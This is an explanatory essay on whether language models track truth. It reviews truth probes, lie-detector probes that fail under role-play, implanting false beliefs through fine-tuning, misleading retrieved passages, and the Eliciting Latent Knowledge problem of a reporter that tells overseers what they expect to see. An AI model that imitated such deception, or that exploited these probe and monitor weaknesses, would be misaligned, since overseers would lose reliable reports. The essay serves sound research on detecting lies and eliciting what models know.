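Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine can exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online. It would still be a postage stamp if it played the same role, in which people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, a large part of meaning consists of relations among concepts, and text contains many of these relations.

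Piantadosi and Hill also explain why a model could recover the relations. Human concepts produced the text, so a learner can work backwards from the text to the concepts, much as physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements. They cite a result from the study of dynamical systems, in which researchers reconstructed the shape of a system with several dimensions from a record of just one. The octopus would still not know what a coconut looks like, but they compare this to people who know a good deal about water without knowing that it is H₂O.

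*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another reply, by Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community that uses the name, and a model trained on the community's writing may inherit the reference. Researchers remain divided. In a 2022 survey, about half of those in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

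These replies are fairly persuasive about meaning but establish much less about truth, because false theories have conceptual roles too. Astrologers' ideas about signs, planets and temperaments are closely connected, and a model can learn the connections from astrology columns. "Libras have friendly personalities" is then meaningful but still false. If human concepts produced the text, a learner recovers from it how people think.

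Learning truth from text also depends on the fact that the world shaped much of what people wrote, and that their records constrain one another. For example, Sydney and Melbourne are about 710 km apart in a straight line, and Canberra is about 250 km from Sydney and 470 km from Melbourne. Suppose a web page puts Canberra 100 km from Sydney. The route through Canberra can't be shorter than the straight line, so Canberra would have to be at least 610 km from Melbourne, which contradicts the 470 km figure. A learner could spot the error from text alone.

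The distances between Australian cities do not show which one is the capital. They would be the same if the capital were Sydney, so a model has to learn the answer from reports of a political decision. Birthdays also have to be learned from reports. Comparing texts can therefore expose errors in subjects where many independent records have to fit together, such as geography, physics and accounting, but it does little to expose errors about arbitrary facts. For those, a model depends on reliable reports, including the ones curators provide.

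### How researchers find a truth direction

*Agentic Large Language Models* also mentions Pavlick's suggestion to settle the debate by looking inside the models. As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers for every token. These vectors, called activations, are the input to probes like the ones Newman and colleagues used to filter claims.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, describe the usual way to train a probe. Researchers feed labelled statements into the model one at a time and record the activations at the last token in one of the middle layers. They then fit a logistic regression,

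P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where a is the activation vector and the fitting procedure chooses the vector w and the number b. The vector w is the truth direction. The further a statement's activations lie along it, the more confidently the probe classifies the statement as true.

Suppose the training statements include "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". A probe can separate these by detecting whether the city and country belong together, without detecting truth. Negated statements show the difference, because "Paris is not in France" contains a matching city and country but is false.

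According to Fu and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell found that probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, while probes trained on both kinds worked across topics. Bürger and colleagues later explained this by showing that true and false statements separate within a plane, which has two directions. In a simplified version using statements about which country a city is in, one number in the activations represents whether the statement is true, and another represents whether the city and country match.

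| Statement | Truth | Match | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Italy | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The two numbers are always equal in the affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those statements will weight both numbers equally. Its score is their sum, which is the same for both negated statements. When the training data also include negations, only the truth number predicts the labels, and the probe learns to ignore the other.

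### Why a model might keep track of truth

Next-token prediction doesn't directly reward truth, so it isn't obvious why a truth direction would exist. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later say the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

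Their evidence from real text is thin. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked as false 2.1% of the events whose status was certain. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an event took place. An article that accurately reports that a union called off a strike would still contain an event marked false, so the figures don't show that false claims cluster.

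The small model is more informative. Each training text consists of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, for example "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from a long list. A model that has memorized the correct attributes can check the first one and use the result to decide how confident to be about the second. The average saving in loss on the second attribute is at most

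H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ),

which is 0.69 when half the texts are correct, 0.50 when 80% are and 0.06 when 99% are.

The model has a single layer, which learns in training to do the check by cancellation. For each subject, the layer adds the attribute it has memorized and subtracts the subject. For each attribute, it adds the matching subject and subtracts the attribute. After "capital of France, Paris", these terms cancel out. After "capital of France, Rome", four terms remain, because the layer has added "Paris" and "capital of Italy" but subtracted "Rome" and "capital of France". If each term has length 1 and they are all at right angles, the result has length 2.

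Layer normalization then divides the whole vector by its length. Suppose the part that predicts the second attribute has length 1. After a true first pair, nothing else is left in the vector, so the prediction keeps its full strength. After a false first pair, the total length is √(1 + 4), or 2.24, so the prediction shrinks to 0.45 and the model becomes less confident. The division also makes true and false texts separable along a straight line, which they were not before.

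Ravfogel and colleagues trained a version with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. It memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but the truth direction appeared rather suddenly after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences went through the same two phases, although each was trained on a single type of fact, such as where people work.

Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, behaved as the hypothesis predicts. For statements about which language someone speaks, the model's probability for the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a vector pointing from the average false statement to the average true one tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences.

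Here, "truth" means the attribute that the training text most often gives for a subject. If most texts named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would mark Canberra as false. Similarly, a model that learns which sources to rely on can end up relying on those that agree with the majority. A curated set could help by changing what the model has memorized, but training only on correct answers would do little to make a model separate true from false. The fully trained version developed a truth direction when ρ was 0.999, but not when it was 1.

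### Probes under role-play

A direction that tracks truth itself should give the same result whoever the model is pretending to be. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this with 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 short answers from three models, half given as an ordinary assistant and half in character. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant said no, while the conspiracy theorist described a secret Hollywood film set.

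They then applied eight probes from earlier research. The scores below, for Llama 3.3 70B, give the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false answer above every true one scores 0.

| Training data for the probe | Original instructions | Same persona for both answers | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
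| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies in the same chat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The scores in the first column look good, but a probe could get them by detecting the persona in the instructions, since every false answer came with one. When the researchers put both the true and the false answers after the same persona's instructions, two of these probes did worse than guessing.

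The compliance test helps explain why. Each question specifies an answer format, such as 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two options are "(13)" and "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes ranked the wrong sum in the right brackets higher. The one exception ranked false answers above true ones on other tests. In most training data for probes, the true answer is also the one that follows instructions, so the probes had apparently learned to detect instruction-following. A probe trained on plain statements outside a chat barely worked on a new kind of text, scoring only 0.628 on the original answers.

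The new probe's training data include questions the model has been told to answer incorrectly, which separates truth from obedience. The probe scored at least 0.9 on the persona answers from all three models. Von Klinski and colleagues warn that other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, for example, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with the shared persona.

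Even the new probe has only been shown to recover what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. The researchers wanted to know whether a probe could find knowledge the model already had, so they discarded every question the assistant got wrong. That is sensible for catching lies, but it doesn't show what the probe would do with a misconception the assistant shares, which is the kind of error a curated set is meant to fix.

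### Falsehoods that look like knowledge inside the model

Slocum and colleagues come closer to testing that case. They checked whether models repeated the false claims in the generated documents, and also examined how the models used and represented those claims. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The fine-tuned model applied the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the claim influenced its estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget.

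Most of the implanted claims also survived direct challenges. The researchers told the model that its fine-tuning had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, but this made little difference. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns, and the fine-tuned model often defended it. Longer reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B either. In one case, it noted that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F. The most absurd claims, such as the one about gravity, held up less well.

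Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on Llama 3.3 70B's internal activations, using 200 general-knowledge questions, then tested it on pairs of statements, each containing an implanted false claim and the corresponding fact. Except for the most absurd claims, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact as false. It made similar mistakes when the false claim was only in the model's instructions, even though the model often gave up such a claim when challenged. The probe's output can therefore change with the context, as it did under role-play.

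In a stricter test, researchers looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, and the test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

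Detection also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a statement. The generated documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, so that probe may have picked up the documents' style rather than the model's doubt about their content.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model would recognise errors in its own training text. If a curated set contains a plausible mistake and developers teach it through many varied documents, the model will probably represent it as a fact, and an ordinary truth probe will classify it as true. The same method should work at least as well for true answers, so it could also correct misconceptions if the people who check the answers get them right.

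### Evidence at the time of the question

A model can receive evidence along with the question, from a web search or a database that people have checked, so it doesn't have to store the facts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, compared these options on more than 6,000 claims rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Fifteen models chose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them with macro F1, which averages a model's F1 score over the six ratings. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if all the ratings were equally common.

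Without any evidence, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Versions trained to reason at length scored 0.06 higher on average. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35, but it didn't help Google's Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a page. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, though the comparison between kinds of evidence is more likely to hold.

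The best results came from a curated database. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise about 24,000 PolitiFact articles, then used software to retrieve the summaries most similar to each claim. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that GPT-4o scored 0.90 with these summaries and 0.27 without evidence. The researchers conclude that models are limited by their access to the right information, not by how they reason over it.

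That goes further than the experiment supports. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's rating, every claim in the test had its own summary in the database, and the right summary was among the top six results 98% of the time. A model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its rating. The experiment shows that models can reliably look up a verdict, which is useful, but not that they can weigh evidence on a claim nobody has checked. Search gave models some of the same help, since 46% of GPT-4o's replies with search linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim being tested.

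Looking up checked answers has advantages over training on them. Curators can correct an entry without retraining the model, and users can see where an answer came from. Lookup also avoids the risk that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts will damage the model's other knowledge. But a curated database covers only what people have already checked, and a web search for anything else returns unchecked material.

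In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model is given retrieved documents to answer from. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested what happens when some of the retrieved text is wrong. Without documents, GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of 100 questions from TruthfulQA. Yigit-Sert then asked the questions again with three passages each and told the model to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The correct passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones in the same confident tone.

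| Passages supplied | Of GPT-4o's 74 right answers, number lost |
|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 28 |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 31 |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 34 |
| Three false | 42 |

Most surprisingly, the model lost 28 answers even when none of the passages were false. Software had picked the Wikipedia passages by matching words, and many may not have contained the answer. Yigit-Sert's ratings of how confident the wrong answers sounded support this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 2, their average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three from Wikipedia, so the Wikipedia average was at most 0.4. Most of those wrong answers must have been hesitant, and they may have been statements that the passages didn't settle the question.

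GPT-4o gave only 14 fewer correct answers with three false passages than with three from Wikipedia, but its errors were worse. In one example, it correctly answered that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, then changed its answer to 97 billion when two of the three passages it was given were false. The test is small and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result shows that supplied text can lead a model to replace a right answer with a confident wrong one.

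Search therefore adds recent events, obscure details and a visible source, but the model still has to choose which text to rely on while answering, often between pages it has never seen. A source's reputation helps only up to a point. In the PolitiFact study, nearly 99% of the sources that the search models cited were generally credible, according to the ratings company NewsGuard. But a credible site can still be wrong about a particular claim, and a new hoax may spread before any credible site covers it. Pictures don't remove the difficulty either, since chatbots accepted the faked Ryanair window.

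Curators could give models practice at this decision by pairing each question with conflicting passages as well as a checked answer. As with truth labels, the writing style shouldn't reveal which passages are true.

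## Questions the curators cannot answer themselves

Curators cannot check the answers to some questions, such as whether a new drug will pass its trials or whether a very long program contains a flaw that every reviewer has missed. A model may have absorbed evidence about these questions that no single person has read. Training it on checked answers to other questions might lead it to report either what that evidence supports or what the curators would conclude.

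Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that researches AI safety.

### Two policies with full marks

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. The AI predicts what a camera would show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake. To predict the video correctly, the AI has to work out that the swap will happen. The developers therefore train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

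Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" answers from what the AI has worked out about the vault, while a "human simulator" gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. Their answers agree whenever people can tell what happened, but differ when the fake looks perfect.

A curated set has the same ambiguity. If it contains 1,000 questions, the model has the information to answer all of them, and the curators have made no mistakes, the human simulator and the direct translator both score 100%, so training can't distinguish them. If the curators are wrong about 30 questions, the human simulator repeats their errors and scores 100%, while the direct translator answers those questions correctly and scores 97%, so training favours the simulator.

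The simulator gains only from errors it can predict. If 20 of the 30 errors were slips, such as misread dates, and 10 came from a misconception that the curators share, the simulator would score 98%. A second checker removes mostly slips, so the simulator would keep its advantage in a carefully checked set. The two policies hardly differ on capitals and birthdays, because a careful checker's answers to such questions are nearly always true.

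Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train a truthful reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be safe, since the set would probably contain no errors. At the error rate Wei and colleagues measured for SimpleQA, 10,000 questions would include about 280 faulty ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising a model only for answers that people are confident are wrong, having another model point out how the checkers might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the result.

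Even a perfect dataset rewards a model equally for telling the truth and for saying what the curators believe. Which policy the model learns then depends on which is easier to learn or, in the words of Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, on "inscrutable AI reasons".

### Attempts to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues propose ways to favour the direct translator, then look for any conceivable case in which each proposal would fail. One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. For example, a person could plan a trick with the camera, carry it out and record what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. A reporter that simulates an ideal observer, who considers every trick a person could think of, would get them right but still fail to detect a trick that no person could understand.

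Another approach is to penalise computation. Simulating a person's reasoning should take more computation than reporting a fact that the AI has already worked out. However, if the AI represents the vault atom by atom, translating this into a statement about a diamond could take more computation than simulating a person's reasoning.

Developers could also compare answers across many similar situations and penalise contradictions. The reporter might then learn to give whatever answers look consistent to the people checking them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth.

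The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for further ideas. *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, since a human simulator ignores much of that state. A simulator could still earn the reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities a person would consider.

These counterexamples show that the methods could fail, but not how often they would. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that ordinary training on easy cases would produce the direct translator. But they want a method that works however the network reasons, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at about 50%.

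### A model that judges its own answers

Other researchers have tried to do without the curators' labels. In *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, Ryan Greenblatt (2021) suggested asking a model questions, having a second copy of it judge whether the answers are truthful, and training the first copy to produce answers that the second accepts. This requires a list of questions but no answers. A commenter pointed out that developers could simply fine-tune the model on the accepted answers.

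This works only if the model is better at judging answers than at giving them, and if the judge doesn't make the same mistakes as the answerer. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, 20 are popular misconceptions and 20 are inventions. Suppose also that the judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 30% of the inventions and 95% of the misconceptions, because it makes the same mistakes.

| Answers | Before judging | Accepted |
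|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 54 |
| Misconceptions | 20 | 19 |
| Inventions | 20 | 6 |

Among the accepted answers, the share that are right rises from 60% to 68%, but the share that are misconceptions also rises, from 20% to 24%. Fine-tuning on them would discourage inventions but reinforce misconceptions.

Greenblatt expected little improvement in truthfulness and thought the model would probably learn a style that it would judge truthful. The post also proposes giving the judge relevant Wikipedia passages as some outside evidence. Another variant uses two prompts, one with examples answered as a conspiracy theorist would and one with truthful examples. The model would learn to respond to the first prompt the way it responds to the second. That could make its better answers more consistent, but someone still has to decide which examples are truthful.

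Greenblatt planned experiments but gave no results in the post. A commenter had heard of similar experiments, mostly unpublished, that had helped. The closest later tests with published results use a technique called bootstrapping, which feeds a model's own true-or-false judgements back to it as examples.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for both, then subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, to remove the effect of the last word.

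A probe assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

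Across ten datasets and five models, the unsupervised probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after being adjusted so that "yes" and "no" were equally common, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The unsupervised probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA didn't fall, which suggests that activations can hold a right answer when the output is wrong.

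The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. A small curated set would be enough. With a probe that is right 71% of the time, curators could pick the correct reading more than 99% of the time using 50 checked questions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. A probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the probe sets p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, the probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0. Such a probe satisfies the objective as well as a perfect probe for truth.

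The proof shows only that such solutions exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which ones training finds. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts asking whether a film review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than guessing. In many runs, contrast-consistent search had learned to detect the added word perfectly.

In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of each review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In the same way, if the curators' opinion is more prominent in the activations than the truth, the probes will learn to predict that opinion.

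Contrast-consistent search works only if truth is the most prominent difference left after removing the effect of "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies this assumption and tries to fix the method by grouping similar activations and adjusting each group separately. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues found that this fix made little difference on mathematical questions whose prompts included a professor's opinion.

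### From easy questions to hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalisation means training a model on questions that people can answer, in the hope that it will also answer harder ones truthfully. Every curated set relies on this to some extent. It works only if the model applies the rule "say what is true" to the harder questions, and not some other rule that gives the same answers on the easy ones.

Earlier researchers had some success using probes trained on simple statements to pick out correct answers to harder multiple-choice questions. Canavan and colleagues wanted to know whether such results would hold on less convenient data. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on other tasks alongside contrast-consistent search and several other methods.

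One task was to choose the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. In a modified version, the prompt added that a professor favoured one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the solutions' punctuation usually lowered scores by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2, so an authority's opinion seems to be a particularly strong distraction.

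Another task used political statements from PolitiFact. On prompts about a statement's accuracy, nearly all the methods, including the easy-to-hard probe, gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. A similar fault in a curated set on politics could look like partisanship to some users and truthfulness to others.

When nearly all the available training examples were harmless, the easy-to-hard probe did best at telling harmless sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The shortage of malicious examples couldn't affect it because it wasn't trained on any of these sequences. It ranked a harmless sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, but only 67% of the time with the 8-billion-weight version.

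Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical solutions with opinions on political questions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. None of the methods assigned clearly lower confidence to the opinions than to the mathematics. Curators could include opinions and label them as opinions, but they would have to anticipate which kinds users will raise.

A natural way to use a curated set is to combine its labels with unlabelled hard questions. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss on easy questions and the contrast-consistent loss on hard ones. They also combined the votes of up to 256 probes. Both sometimes helped, but neither did so reliably. They didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model, and their single easy dataset, which was about numbers, was much narrower than a large curated set would be. Their results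 are therefore stronger evidence against relying on a few easy examples than against broad coverage.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a whole dataset so that the labels fit together. Their method is called Internal Coherence Maximization. It scores a set of true-or-false labels as

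U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I.

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and I is the number of contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as true. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and the constant α sets the sum's weight.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but less often as the search continues. Because the search can return to earlier claims, it can correct bad starting labels.

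The researchers then fine-tuned or prompted models with the resulting labels.

| Task | Labels from the search | Labels from people or answer keys | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| School mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| More helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | Not tested |

On TruthfulQA and mathematics, the model did almost as well without an answer key as with one. Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet using labels from a version of the search. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. An earlier version of the paper, which Anthropic published in June 2025, used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reported that the assistant trained without human labels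 won 60% of direct comparisons.

The search finds the truth only if the model can predict the true labels from one another more easily than the labels in any rival set. A coherent false view could score higher. Suppose a dataset contains ten health claims, and the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 when shown the other correct labels, but gives each label a homeopath would choose a probability of 0.9 when shown the homeopath's other labels. With α = 50, the correct set scores −112 and the homeopath's scores −53. Neither set contains a contradiction, so the search would select the homeopath's labels.

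Wen and colleagues found a related limit when they tested the method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model does not associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. The method can only bring out concepts that are already prominent in the model.

The TruthfulQA result seems to be evidence against the worry about false views, since people often get its questions wrong, but that evidence may be weak. The set had been public for years, and other texts correct many of the misconceptions it covers. Its true answers are also worded differently from its false ones, which could make the correct labels easier to predict from one another.

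Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the contradiction check for TruthfulQA leaked some information from the answer key into the search, because it grouped answers by their correct labels. For example, the dataset marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as false answers to one question about Europe's biggest non-capital city, so the check required all four to get the same label. They can't all be the biggest, which made "false" the obvious choice. The leak can't explain the whole result, because Wen and colleagues found only a moderate drop on TruthfulQA when they removed the check.

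Much simpler methods did nearly as well. Shrivastava and colleagues gave the model examples with random labels, which alone closed 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correct ones. Bootstrapping with a contradiction check closed 83–100%. The random labels can't have taught the model what is true, so much of the improvement on these tests must come from showing it what the task is.

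When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell almost to the level of guessing. The researchers didn't run Internal Coherence Maximization at this size, but the result supports building large curated sets for questions that people can answer, because a model can learn something new from correct labels, while its own labels mainly draw out what it has already learned.

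They also had trouble reproducing the original method with its published code. On the task of choosing the better reply, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without an answer key, they could not have known to stop at the peak.

In their harder tests, Canavan and colleagues replaced the search with bootstrapping, which takes less compute. Bootstrapping did better than other methods on a dataset of online comments with a distracting feature, but on the PolitiFact statements it too followed political leaning instead of accuracy. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed when nobody has correct answers to check against.

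### Answers that arrive later

Curators can compare a method with human judgment on questions that people answer badly, if another source has the answers. For example, Wen and colleagues showed people pairs of blog posts and asked which was more likely to be by a man. People were right 60% of the time, while the unsupervised method was right about 80% of the time. The researchers could tell that the method was more accurate, and didn't merely disagree with people, only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

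In other fields, the answer comes later. Curators could collect questions about whether a drug will pass a trial or whether an experiment will replicate in another laboratory. They would record what expert checkers expect, keep the questions out of training and mark the models' answers once the results are known. Christiano and colleagues note that labels from a source better than human judgement would favour the direct translator over the human simulator, and such labels are equally useful for testing.

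Suppose the checkers are right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A model that perfectly predicts their answers also scores 80%. Another model correctly answers 90 of the 200 questions they got wrong but misses 40 of the 800 they got right, so it scores 85%. A split of 90 to 40 is very unlikely to be luck. With only 100 questions, the same rates would give a split of 9 to 4, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Curators therefore need many questions that the checkers will get wrong, but they can't know in advance which ones those are.

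A score of 85% would show that the model was not merely repeating these checkers, but it could still be simulating better-informed ones, like the ideal observer in the vault. The test also provides little evidence about questions that never get an answer. Once the results are public, they will enter the web text used for pretraining, so each batch of questions can test only models whose training ended before the answers appeared.
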